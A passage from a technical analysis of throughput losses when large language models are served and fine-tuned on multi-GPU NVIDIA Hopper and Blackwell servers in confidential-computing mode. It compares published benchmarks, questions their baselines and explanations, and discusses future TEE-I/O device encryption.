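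NCCL then falls back to direct transfers, in which the GPUs pass partial sums to one another in a ring or a tree and add them on their own cores. This uses more bandwidth and leaves fewer cores for the model. According to NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27*, a ring can occupy 16 or more of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (the blocks of cores that run kernels), while in-switch arithmetic needs 6 or fewer.

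Some fast kernels also stop working in confidential mode. SGLang can use a kernel that combines the all-reduce with the normalization step after it, but that kernel required a multicast buffer, so in confidential mode the engine had to run the two operations separately. NVIDIA has since written a version that uses ordinary shared GPU memory. NVIDIA used that version in its tests, as did Asad and Grunseid. Expert parallelism loses little without multicast, because its all-to-all traffic contains no sums for the switch to compute.

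Sources conflict on whether Hopper loses multicast too. Verma and Drean write that it doesn't, since Hopper's switches are inside the trusted area, which they say is why Hopper loses less performance than Blackwell when several GPUs work together. But NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) lists CUDA's multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and it has no entry for Blackwell's multi-GPU mode. NCCL is the only communication library that NVIDIA supports on a confidential eight-GPU Hopper server, and it might reach the switch by a route that other programs can't use. If it doesn't, missing multicast can't explain why Blackwell loses more performance than Hopper.

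### Three models under load

Three teams measured throughput for large mixture-of-experts models:

- Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s with tensor parallelism across all eight. The model has 229 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion of them for each token. They used SGLang with the changes for confidential mode, and left overlapped scheduling and CUDA graphs on.
- NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, on a server with B300s. It also used SGLang with the changes, but did not publish how it divided the model or how often it repeated each run.
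- Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight B300s with tensor parallelism across all eight. They used vLLM 0.21 without changes.

The table gives throughput losses. The figures under the first three models' names are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer.

| Requests in progress | MiniMax, adapted SGLang (1,024 / 2,048) | Qwen, adapted SGLang (1,024 / 1,024) | Qwen, adapted SGLang (8,192 / 1,024) | Kimi, unmodified vLLM |
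|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3% | | | 48% (short prompts) |
| 4 | | 2.0% | 3.5% | 48% (short prompts) |
| 8 | −0.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | |
| 16 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 37% (long prompts) |
| 32 | 2.8 to 3.6% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 30% (long prompts) |
| 64 | 5.4% | 6.2% | 2.3% | |
| 128 | 5.4% | 7.5% | 3.5% | |
| 256 | | 4.6% | 3.6% | |

Asad and Grunseid's MiniMax result for 32 requests comes from repeated runs. Their other MiniMax results are single runs, and the small gains at 1 and 8 requests are noise. At 32 requests, one run gave 4.8 percent and another gave 1.1 percent, so the result in any one cell is weak evidence.

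NVIDIA's headline figure of up to 98 percent of normal performance applies to the best settings. Of the company's 14 reported performance losses, two are 2 percent or less, and the average is 3.9 percent.

The two adapted series agree closely. With 1,024 tokens in and out and 32 requests, NVIDIA measured a 6.3 percent loss, and Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 5.2 and 7.0 percent in two separate runs with MiniMax. Together the series are better evidence than either alone, because different companies ran different models on different Blackwell chips. However, both companies benefit from a low figure, and both used nearly the same software.

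Load has opposite effects on the two kinds of engine. Kimi, on the unmodified engine, lost the most speed when serving a single user, whereas MiniMax, on the adapted engine, lost none in that case. Exchanges between GPUs add a delay to each step of the unmodified engine, and a bigger batch spreads that delay over more tokens. The adapted engine evidently has almost none of that added delay. MiniMax took 5.8 milliseconds per token for a single user, so an exchange delay of 1.3 milliseconds would have reduced its speed by 18 percent.

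The adapted engine probably avoids the exchange delay because its own all-reduce kernel writes directly into the other GPUs' memory and runs as part of a recorded graph, while NCCL starts each exchange as a separate operation. If so, the delay of 10 to 15 microseconds comes mostly from starting each exchange, and software can remove more of it than Verma and Drean expect.

The Kimi results don't separate the contributions of each cause. The two settings with few requests used short prompts and the two with many used long ones, so the fall in the loss from 48 to 30 percent could come from load, prompt length or both. Between 16 and 32 requests, both with long prompts, the loss fell from 37 to 30 percent, which is a cleaner comparison. Kimi is also a different model, and its normal runs may have benefited from multicast.

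### Short answers lose the most

Answer length has a larger effect on the adapted engine than load. Asad and Grunseid kept MiniMax at 32 requests with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and varied only the length of the answers. A request's total time follows from the throughput. If N requests are always in progress, each produces n tokens, and the server generates T tokens per second, then one request takes

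R = N × n / T

| Answer length (tokens) | Throughput loss | Time per request, mode off | Time per request, mode on | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% | 4.82 s | 5.63 s | 0.81 s |
| 512 | 10.1% | 7.12 s | 7.92 s | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 | 7.0% | 12.84 s | 13.82 s | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 (repeated runs) | 2.8 to 3.6% | 25.3 to 25.4 s | 26.1 to 26.3 s | 0.73 to 0.95 s |

The added time is about 0.8 seconds however long the answer is, so decoding adds almost no delay. The delay occurs when the engine takes in a request. While one request runs, the engine takes in about 32 others, and each of them delays all the requests already running. The 0.8 seconds therefore works out to about 25 milliseconds per new request.

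This also explains why MiniMax loses more under heavier load. With 64 requests in progress, the same division gives 28 milliseconds, and with 128 it gives 19. With one request, an extra 25 milliseconds is too small to notice in an answer that takes 12 seconds.

Asad and Grunseid also locate the delay there and attribute it to the prompt's all-reduce traffic, which NVLink has to encrypt. They describe it as a minimum delay set by the hardware, which software cannot remove. The data fit their location for the delay, but their explanation of its cause is doubtful.

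In the 60-layer example, a prompt of 1,024 tokens means 120 all-reduces of about 8 megabytes each. Slower links and the fixed delay together add about 19 microseconds to each, or 2.3 milliseconds per prompt, which is a tenth of the delay needed to explain the measurements. The added time should also grow with prompt length, but requests with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers took an extra 0.55 seconds, less than the increase for prompts a quarter as long.

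Slow kernel launches are a more likely cause. Each launch takes about 27 microseconds longer in a confidential group of eight B200s. One step could plausibly need 900 launches per prompt, which would add about 25 milliseconds. If slow launches are the cause, better graphs for prompt processing would recover much of the loss.

Asad and Grunseid report one piece of evidence for the opposite view. The GPUs were busier in confidential mode, which they interpret as time spent on encrypted traffic. But GPUs waiting for one another inside a communication kernel may also look busy. Counting the launches while the engine processes one prompt would settle most of the question.

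Under either explanation, operators can expect a performance loss of about 3 percent for a service that returns long answers on an adapted engine, and should plan for 10 to 15 percent for one that returns a short classification or a few sentences.

### NVIDIA's baseline

Another uncertainty in NVIDIA's benchmark concerns the run with confidential mode off. The list of settings includes the line "Baseline: Without –enable-symm-mem". This option turns on symmetric memory, in which every GPU reserves a buffer at the same virtual address, so that NCCL can use kernels that need less coordination between the GPUs. NVIDIA reports that symmetric memory makes exchanges of small and medium messages up to 2.5 times as fast on eight-GPU servers, and the benchmark's NCCL version is recent enough to include the feature.

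The comparison is fair, since NVIDIA says it held everything else constant. But a customer who doesn't need confidentiality would choose the fastest normal configuration, and NVIDIA hasn't shown that it used that as its baseline. If symmetric memory had made the normal server 10 percent faster without speeding up the confidential one, the reported losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent would become 10 to 16 percent.

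Nobody has published how much the option speeds up this model, and the gain may be small because large exchanges benefit less. It is also unclear if the option works in confidential mode. PyTorch describes multicast as an optional part of symmetric memory, available "if supported", which suggests that the rest of symmetric memory might work without multicast. If so, both servers would speed up and the loss might hardly change.

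gentic.news, citing a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, reports a much larger slowdown than NVIDIA does. Qwen3.5-397B on SGLang reportedly ran 61 percent slower because confidential mode lacks multicast. The report is secondhand and gives no configuration, so it deserves little weight. The two results could still be compatible if Verda compared a normal server that used multicast with a confidential one that lacked NVIDIA's replacement kernel. Four runs on one server, with confidential mode and the option each on and off, would show how much NVIDIA's low figure depends on its baseline.

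### Narrower splits

Asad and Grunseid repeated the whole MiniMax series with the model split across four GPUs. At the setting with repeated runs, the loss was 1.5 percent, down from about 3 percent on eight GPUs. They attribute this to having fewer GPUs in each all-reduce, which means less encrypted traffic. But for 256-token answers, where the loss was largest, the four-GPU server lost 15 percent, no less than the eight-GPU server.

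The better reason to use four GPUs instead of eight is higher throughput per GPU, which has little to do with encryption. With 32 requests in confidential mode, four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second and eight produced about 2,500, so each GPU in the smaller group produced almost twice as many tokens. A heavier load would give eight GPUs more to do and narrow this gap.

On unmodified vLLM the narrower split clearly reduces the loss. Verma and Drean ran Kimi both ways on the B300s:

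| Requests | Loss, split across four GPUs | Loss, split across eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

The eight-GPU losses for 1 and 4 requests don't match the 48 percent in the paper's other table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even so, four GPUs lost less than eight at every load. The paper recommends running two four-GPU copies of a model instead of one eight-GPU copy, especially for services with few simultaneous users. This only works if the model fits in the memory of four GPUs.

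### Tensor and expert parallelism with long prompts

Expert parallelism avoids the all-reduce but still sends data between GPUs for every token. Asad and Grunseid tested how each kind of split performs on long prompts, using 32 requests with 256-token answers. They ran MiniMax on four B200s and split its attention layers (which relate tokens to one another) across pairs of GPUs. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight B200s without tensor parallelism. Each GPU computed attention for its own requests, and all eight shared the experts.

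| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax, attention split: loss | Added time per request | Qwen, attention not split: loss | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8k | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16k | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32k | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.8% | 0.8 s |

Asad and Grunseid conclude that long prompts increase the overhead with tensor parallelism and reduce it with expert parallelism. The percentages are hard to compare because the two series differed in model, number of GPUs and number format of the weights as well as layout, although they write that only the layout differed. Qwen's requests took more than four times as long with the longest prompts as with the shortest, which by itself shrinks any fixed delay as a share of the total.

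Added time is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how slow the model is. As prompts grew eightfold, it quadrupled for MiniMax but did not grow for Qwen, which supports the paper's conclusion. The noise in Qwen's last row is about 0.8 seconds, as large as the measurement itself, but a delay that grew like MiniMax's would have reached almost 5 seconds, enough to be visible.

Link bandwidth probably does matter here. In the 60-layer example, slower all-reduces would add about a second to processing 32 prompts of 32,000 tokens each, a third of the time MiniMax lost. With 1,000-token prompts, they would add about 0.03 seconds.

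Another of their results doesn't fit the growth with prompt length. With tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs, MiniMax had no measurable loss on prompts of 32,000 tokens. That run had 16 requests, half as many as in the table, with answers of 2,048 tokens, and each request took 28 seconds. At that load, the delay should have been about half of the 3.1 seconds, or some 5 percent, which is more than the noise. The run kept overlapped scheduling and graphs for prompt processing on, while the series in the table turned both off to isolate other changes. Part of the growth with prompt length may therefore come from settings that no operator would choose. Running one model on the same eight GPUs with both layouts would show how much.

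Asad and Grunseid also write that expert, data and pipeline parallelism add essentially no overhead in confidential mode. However, they did not measure pipeline parallelism, and their own Qwen run lost 11 percent of its performance with prompts of 4,000 tokens. An operator with long prompts and short answers has some reason to try expert parallelism first, but the evidence is too limited to choose it without testing.

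### Splitting work between servers

Large services often process prompts on one group of GPUs and decode on another, so that long prompts don't interrupt other users' answers. Each new request seems to delay everyone else on the MiniMax server by 25 milliseconds, which would make this split attractive in confidential mode. The prompt's cache must then move from the first group to the second, and the route it takes determines whether the split is practical.

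The cache normally travels between servers by GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so the cache has to pass through the CPUs of both servers and a bounce buffer at each end. A 33-gigabyte cache for a long document takes about 3 seconds to enter a confidential B300, and it would take another 3 to leave the first GPU unless the transfers overlap. Nobody has published a measurement of a complete service of this kind.

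Within one server, NVLink is much faster. Yin and Wang copied data between two B300s in the same confidential virtual machine at 510 gigabytes per second, though they did not measure the speed with confidential mode off. At that rate, the same cache would cross in about 65 milliseconds. When they disabled NVLink, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network protocol at about 10 megabytes per second, and the same transfer would take 55 minutes. Operators who want to separate the two phases in confidential mode should keep both on GPUs joined by NVLink.

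## Training on several GPUs, from the 2025 estimate to 2026 measurements

Training moves far more data between GPUs than serving does. In the 60-layer serving example, each all-reduce carried about 260 kilobytes, while GPUs that train a model together may exchange several gigabytes in one step. Published figures for throughput lost to encryption during training range from 10 percent to more than 98 percent. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the highest losses in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, using software to imitate the encryption between GPUs. The other figures were measured in 2026 on eight-GPU servers running in confidential mode.

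### How GPUs add up their gradients

In the forward pass of a training step, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. The GPU then uses the gradients to update the weights. With data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Before each update, the GPUs add up their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which keeps the copies identical.

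NCCL usually arranges the GPUs in a ring. Suppose three GPUs each cut their gradients into chunks a, b and c. GPU 0 starts with a<sub>0</sub>, b<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>0</sub>, GPU 1 starts with a<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>1</sub>, and so on.

| Step | GPU 0 sends to GPU 1 | GPU 1 sends to GPU 2 | GPU 2 sends to GPU 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a<sub>0</sub> | b<sub>1</sub> | c<sub>2</sub> |
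| 2 | c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> | a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub> | b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> |
| 3 | full sum of b | full sum of c | full sum of a |
| 4 | full sum of a | full sum of b | full sum of c |

In steps 1 and 2, each GPU adds its own gradients to the chunk it receives, so after step 2 it holds the full sum of one chunk. In steps 3 and 4, the GPUs pass these sums around the ring until each GPU has all three.

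If the links may carry only ciphertext, both GPUs must do cryptographic work for every transfer in the table. In step 1, GPU 0 encrypts a<sub>0</sub> and computes its tag, and GPU 1 checks the tag, decrypts the chunk and adds a<sub>1</sub>. In step 4, GPU 0 forwards a sum that it received in step 3, but it has to decrypt the sum and encrypt it again because it shares a different key with GPU 1 than with GPU 2.

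Each GPU therefore encrypts once and decrypts once per step. A ring of n GPUs takes 2(n − 1) steps, so in one all-reduce each GPU performs

4 × (n − 1)

cryptographic operations. That is 8 for three GPUs, 12 for four and 28 for eight. The amount of data grows more slowly, because a larger ring cuts the gradients into smaller chunks. For m bytes of gradients, each GPU sends 2m(n − 1)/n bytes, which is m with two GPUs and 1.5m with four. Going from two GPUs to four triples the number of operations but adds only half to the data, so it matters a great deal whether encryption has a fixed cost per operation or a cost per byte.

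PyTorch's data-parallel library collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket is full, while the GPU continues the backward pass. Most of the communication therefore overlaps with computation. Larger models fill more buckets. Lee and colleagues counted 5 all-reduces per step for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 142 for GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. With four GPUs, each GPU performs 60 cryptographic operations per step for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2-XL.

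### The estimate from emulated encryption

Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California timed training steps for six models, two each from the ResNet, BERT and GPT-2 families. On two GPUs, a step with encryption took from 1.97 times (ResNet-50) to 16.78 times (GPT-2-Large) as long as one without. On four GPUs, steps with encryption took 8.68 times as long on average, a throughput loss of 88 percent. GPT-2-XL steps took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight, throughput losses of 97.6 and 98.8 percent.

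The 8.68 figure is probably a geometric mean. GPT-2-Large also ran about 42 times slower on four GPUs, and with two such results among six models, the ordinary average would be at least 16.

The researchers then increased the bucket size, so there were fewer, larger all-reduces. The table shows their results for GPT-2-XL on two GPUs, with the total calculated from the other two columns.

| Bucket setting (MB) | Data per all-reduce (MB) | All-reduces per step | Encryption time for each (default = 1) | Total encryption time (default = 100) |
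|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 | 145 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 123 | 49 | 1.08 | 36 |
| 200 | 246 | 26 | 1.24 | 22 |
| 400 | 430 | 9 | 1.60 | 10 |
| 800 | 861 | 8 | 2.69 | 15 |

With the 400-megabyte setting, training GPT-2-XL still took 1.62 times as long as normal on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four, equivalent to throughput losses of 38 and 67 percent.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that the setting made four-GPU training 7.31 times faster, but dividing 41.6 by 7.31 gives 5.7, not 3.03. In the table, nine all-reduces of 430 megabytes total 3.9 gigabytes, while the other rows total 6 or 7 gigabytes, so the best row may undercount its transfers. The gain from larger buckets is large enough to hold despite both discrepancies.

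In the emulation, encryption time depended mostly on the number of operations. Nearly tripling the data in an all-reduce, from 44 to 123 megabytes, increased its encryption time by only 8 percent. Total encryption time roughly tripled from two GPUs to four, in line with the number of operations rather than the amount of data.

A test of sharded training fits this pattern. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores only part of the weights and gathers the rest when it needs them. Trained this way on two GPUs, GPT-2-XL used five exchanges per step and took 21 percent longer with encryption, a throughput loss of 17 percent. The small number of exchanges is a better explanation for the small loss than the one Lee and colleagues give, which is that the GPUs exchange less data. Every GPU still has to collect the weights it doesn't store.

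### Encryption on the GPU's own cores

None of these multi-GPU figures come from GPUs in confidential mode, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine when Lee and colleagues did their work. They instead wrote CUDA kernels that encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the gradients on the GPU's ordinary cores, which also do the training. For the CPU's share of the encryption, they used OpenSSL, a standard software library.

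The tag calculation was the hard part, because each stage needs the result of the previous one and a GPU is fast only when it can do many things at once. The researchers split the calculation into as many as 65,536 separate chains, each labelled with its position. This method reached its limit at 800 megabytes (see the table), where there was more work than the GPU could do in parallel.

They checked their software against a single H100 that was actually in confidential mode. Training times differed by an average of 1.3 percent for the language models, and by 16 and 13 percent for the two image models. They attribute the larger gap to OpenSSL, which encrypted 1.82 gigabytes per second on their CPU, compared with the 4 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA claims for its own software.

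This check covers only the path between CPU and GPU, because a single GPU has no other GPU to exchange gradients with. The close match for language models is also weak evidence, since batches of text are small and encrypting them takes little time in either system. The check included no comparison for the kernels that produced the slowdowns of 8.68 and 41.6.

Verma and Drean describe the study as an analysis of multi-GPU Hopper "with emulated drivers". It emulated the encryption that both the drivers and the hardware would have carried out, although no Hopper server encrypts traffic between GPUs. Lee and colleagues justify this setup by assuming a stronger attacker, who can tap the links. They add that Hopper's eight-GPU mode doesn't suit research groups, which often use fewer GPUs.

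Blackwell encrypts NVLink with dedicated hardware, but support came late. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one reply promised the feature for the B200 in a coming release, and a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with the 590 driver.

A rough estimate from the published numbers is that the emulated encryption was more than 200 times slower than this hardware. Normal training steps on two GPUs took between 200 and 800 milliseconds, depending on the model. Even if GPT-2-XL was at the bottom of that range, a slowdown of 41.6 times added about 8.1 seconds to each step. That is 4.8 milliseconds for each of the 1,704 operations, which each handled a chunk of about 11 megabytes. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two confidential B300s, and at that rate the same chunk would take 22 microseconds to transfer, including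 encryption.

The B200 measurements allow a rough estimate of how much encrypted links would slow the same job. GPT-2-XL exchanges about 6.4 gigabytes of gradients per step. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured all-reduce speeds of 185 gigabytes per second with confidential computing off and 156 with it on, so the exchange would take 6.4 milliseconds longer. The fixed delay of 10.8 microseconds per all-reduce would add another 1.6 milliseconds. The total of 8 milliseconds is at most 4 percent of a step, and much of it would overlap with the backward pass. Larger buckets could save only about 1.5 milliseconds. The estimate leaves out overhead outside the links, such as slower kernel launches.

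The slowdowns of 8.68 and 41.6 are therefore a reasonable indication of the risk for chips without encryption hardware on their links, where software would have to do the same work, but they are not predictions for any NVIDIA server. The count of cryptographic operations also applies to any ring that encrypts each transfer separately, however long each operation takes.

### Measurements on eight-GPU servers

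Two companies published training results from real confidential servers in June 2026. Both sell services that run in this mode.

Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's models on eight B200s with Megatron-core and TransformerEngine, NVIDIA's libraries for training large models. One was a dense model with 41 billion parameters, split across all eight GPUs by tensor parallelism. They trained it with 16-bit numbers (bf16) and again with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which take less arithmetic. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, split by expert parallelism.

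Verma and Drean fine-tuned models with NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel on eight H200s and on eight B300s. For each model they compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which updates only a few added weights. They ran each job once per mode and took the median speed after warm-up, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

| GPUs | Model and method | Step time, mode off | Step time, mode on | Slowdown factor | Throughput loss |
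|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 41B dense, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 | 11.7% |
| 8 B200 | 41B dense, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 | 19.4% |
| 8 B200 | 43B mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 | 10.0% |
| 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | | | 1.22 | 18.0% |
| 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | | | 1.48 | 32.3% |
| 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | | | 1.27 | 21.0% |
| 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | | | 1.42 | 29.7% |

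The B200 losses are calculated from the published step times, so the first is 11.7 percent rather than the 11.5 percent that the rounded slowdown factor of 1.13 would give. Verma and Drean publish losses but no step times, so their slowdown factors are calculated from those losses.

Asad and Grunseid summarize their training steps as 10 to 13 percent longer, which leaves out the 8-bit run at 24 percent.

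The table can't show which chip loses the most performance, because the H200 and B300 rows involve different models and all the B200 jobs used different software from the others. For an operator fine-tuning a model on one server, the best planning figures are losses of about 20 percent for full fine-tuning and 30 percent for LoRA. At a 30 percent loss, the same job needs 43 percent more GPU time.

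### Why LoRA loses more

LoRA shortens each step because the GPUs skip most of the work of calculating gradients for the fixed weights and have few weights to update, though they still run the whole model forward and carry the error back through every layer. Verma and Drean argue that the CPU still has to do much the same work around each step, including launching kernels, moving data and coordinating the GPUs. The added delay therefore stays about the same but takes up a larger share of each step.

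The earlier formula for a fixed delay, S = 1 + c/t, provides a check on this. On the B300s, the added delay c was 0.27 of the normal step time t for full fine-tuning and 0.42 for LoRA. If c was the same for both, the normal LoRA step must have taken 63 percent as long as the normal full fine-tuning step.

That roughly matches the arithmetic. Verma and Drean estimate that the backward pass takes about twice the work of the forward pass, so a full step is about three units. About half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which LoRA mostly skips, so LoRA needs about two of the three units, or 67 percent.

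The H200 results fit less well. There c/t was 0.22 for full fine-tuning and 0.48 for LoRA, so if the delay were the same for both, a LoRA step would have to take only 46 percent as long as a full fine-tuning step. LoRA probably had a larger delay on that server as well as a shorter step, possibly because the added weights bring extra small kernels into every layer, and each needs a launch. With one run per mode, noise could also account for part of the difference.

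### Whether the training loss is a hardware floor

Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire loss in training performance to encrypted traffic between GPUs and call it a "hardware floor" that software can't recover. They point out that GPU utilization was the same with confidential computing on and off, and that the GPUs drew more power with it off, which they interpret as less time stalled on communication. But a GPU also stalls when it waits for a late command, so lower power draw doesn't identify the cause.

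The paper's bandwidth figures are hard to reconcile with the claim. At the measured all-reduce speeds, an exchange takes 1.19 times as long with confidential mode on. The mode added 1.85 seconds to the dense model's 16-bit step. For slower links to add that much, the GPUs would normally have to spend about 10 of the step's 13.95 seconds waiting on exchanges that don't overlap with arithmetic. The mode added 3.5 seconds to the 8-bit step, and the same calculation gives 19 seconds of exchanges in a step that lasts only 14.5.

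Bandwidth alone therefore can't explain the 8-bit result, unless all-reduces slow down much more on eight B200s than on the four where the speeds were measured. That is possible, because a normal eight-GPU run may have used the switches to do arithmetic, which isn't available on Blackwell in confidential mode.

The paper's explanation for the 8-bit run has another problem. Asad and Grunseid write that 8-bit training shortens the step but leaves the traffic between GPUs unchanged, so the traffic takes a larger share of the step. In their measurements, however, the 8-bit step was longer than the 16-bit step even with confidential mode off, and turning the mode on added almost twice as much time to the 8-bit step as to the 16-bit step. If the volume of traffic was the same, something else must have grown. A plausible source is the extra kernels and small exchanges that maintain the scaling factors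 8-bit training needs to keep values in range. The paper's advice to use 16-bit numbers for confidential training still holds, since the 8-bit run was slower in both modes.

The H200 results are stronger evidence against a floor set by encryption. Full fine-tuning lost 18 percent there and LoRA lost 32 percent, although Hopper's links carry plaintext. LoRA also has far fewer gradients to exchange than full fine-tuning, so if the exchange of gradients were the main cost, LoRA should have lost less, and it lost more on both chips. (This second point is weaker if the fixed weights were spread over the GPUs, which would then have to send them to one another. The post doesn't describe how the jobs divided the model.)

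Verma and Drean instead attribute the slowdown to overhead at the edges of each step, mainly from kernel launches, copies between CPU and GPU, encrypted CPU memory and the coordination of exchanges. Slow launches are a plausible cause, because PyTorch normally launches training kernels one at a time, without the CUDA graphs that reduce launch overhead in inference. At about 27 extra microseconds per launch on eight B200s, 69,000 launches would account for the 1.85 seconds added to the 16-bit step, and 130,000 for the 3.5 seconds added to the 8-bit step. A 14-second step could include that many launches if it processes its batch in small pieces, but neither company reports the number.

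The launch explanation also has a weakness. As in serving, a slow launch doesn't delay the job while the GPU still has work queued. Training kernels are large, so many of the launch delays would have no effect, and the true number of launches would have to be higher to explain the slowdown. Most likely, several sources of overhead contribute, in proportions that depend on the job, and encryption on the links is a minor one.

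Changing the batch size would help separate the two explanations. With tensor parallelism, doubling the batch size roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic between GPUs but leaves the number of launches the same. The percentage loss should therefore hardly change if encrypted traffic causes it, but fall by almost half if launches or other fixed delays do. The test needs only the eight B200s that Asad and Grunseid already used and enough free GPU memory for the larger batch.

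The answer determines how much of the loss is permanent. On a single GPU, changes to inference engines removed most of the loss seen with unmodified software. Nobody has published similar work on training, so the 10 to 32 percent loss applies to current software and may shrink as the software improves. Verma and Drean expect that slow launches can be fixed but regard the loss of arithmetic in the switches as more structural.

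### Beyond one server

All seven results in the table come from a single server with eight GPUs, and the largest model has 70 billion parameters. There seem to be no public measurements of confidential training across several servers, let alone of a frontier run with tens of thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA's 2026 benchmarks cover only inference.

The single-server figures can't be directly extrapolated to large runs, where GPUs in different servers also have to combine their gradients. In confidential mode, that traffic takes a much slower path through the CPUs at both ends. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck in such runs, but they did not test this.

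## Encryption by the device itself, whole racks and other makers' chips

Transfers between servers and copies within a single server are both slow because a GPU is not allowed to access a confidential virtual machine's private memory. With TEE-I/O, the virtual machine would check the GPU and then give it access to that memory, while circuits at both ends of the PCIe link would encrypt the data.

### How a device enters the trusted area

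TEE-I/O combines three standards. SPDM lets a device prove its identity, IDE encrypts the PCIe link, and TDISP governs how a virtual machine takes a device into its trusted area. A GPU would join in six steps:

1. A security manager on the CPU side opens a session with the GPU, which proves its identity and reports its firmware. On AMD's processors the manager is firmware in a coprocessor. On Intel's and Arm's it is software in a protected mode of the CPU.
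2. The manager and the GPU install matching keys at the two ends of the PCIe link. From then on the hardware encrypts and authenticates whatever crosses it.
3. The GPU locks its configuration, so that the host cannot change it during the checks that follow.
4. The virtual machine examines the evidence about the GPU. The host may have delivered that evidence, so the virtual machine compares it with digests from the security manager.
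5. The virtual machine accepts the GPU, which switches to its running state.
6. The processor lets the GPU read and write private memory directly.

The last step lifts the block on device access to private memory. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, the hardware that checks memory requests from devices normally refuses requests for private pages and allows requests for shared ones. Bounce buffers exist because of that rule.

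The host runs the machine and could install the link keys itself. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, the request that brought this code into Linux, says a security manager is used because a confidential virtual machine can later ask it to certify the device without relying on the host.

Every part of the system has to support encryption by the device. The AMD primer lists the platform, the device and the virtual machine's software, and Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must pass encrypted traffic through. If one part lacks support, transfers fall back to the bounce buffer. The virtual machine also has to accept the GPU before the driver starts work. *device core*, a proposed change to Linux, calls acceptance "a violent operation" because memory mappings made earlier do not survive it.

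### Which overheads should disappear

| Overhead in confidential mode | Size on Blackwell | Expected effect of TEE-I/O |
|---|---|---|
| Large copies between CPU and GPU | 55.5 GB/s falls to 11.3 on a B300 | Should mostly disappear |
| Token readback that blocks the scheduler | 2 to 4 ms per step for a small model on unmodified SGLang | Should disappear if the driver lets the copy return early again |
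| Slower kernel launches | 12 µs each on one B200, more in a group of eight | Unclear |
| Delay per exchange over NVLink | 10 to 15 µs | Stays |
| No arithmetic in the switches | Not measured separately | Stays |

The prediction in the first row is the safest. Encryption in the link hardware would free the CPU core that now encrypts each large copy, but authentication tags would still use some of the link's bandwidth.

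Faster copies would help servers that keep part of a model in CPU memory, since their throughput fell almost in proportion to link speed. A one-time model load would speed up less. At 55.5 gigabytes per second, the 63 gigabytes of GPT-OSS-120B would cross the link in 1.1 seconds instead of 5.6, but the whole load took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader.

If the GPU could write new tokens straight into private memory, the readback could finish in the background, as it does with confidential computing off. Verma and Drean therefore expect TEE-I/O to close the gap "substantially". Adapted engines already get most of this benefit from a worker thread, and Verma and Drean also expect NVIDIA to move some of these fixes into its driver. TEE-I/O would therefore help unmodified engines most, and an adapted engine on one GPU could gain only the last few percent of performance.

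TEE-I/O's effect on kernel launches is harder to predict. With confidential computing off, the CPU writes commands into a queue in its own memory, and the GPU fetches them directly. TEE-I/O would allow direct fetching again, which might restore normal launch times. But most of the added time goes to setup before any encryption, and launches slow down further in a group of eight GPUs, even though each GPU has the same link to the CPU. At least part of the delay therefore probably comes from the GPU's firmware or driver, and a faster link would not remove that part.

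Dedicated encryption hardware may not remove all of the delay, since Blackwell's NVLink connections have it and short exchanges over them are still delayed. TEE-I/O changes only PCIe, so it would not remove that NVLink delay or restore the arithmetic lost in Blackwell's switches.

### Support in Linux and in NVIDIA's drivers

Linux developers divided the work into four phases, according to slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference in December 2025. Phase 1 authenticates the device and encrypts the link, phase 2 lets a virtual machine lock and accept the device, phase 3 opens private memory to it, and phase 4 adds full attestation. Speed improves only with phase 3, because until then the data passes through shared memory and the CPU has to encrypt it in software before the link encrypts it again.

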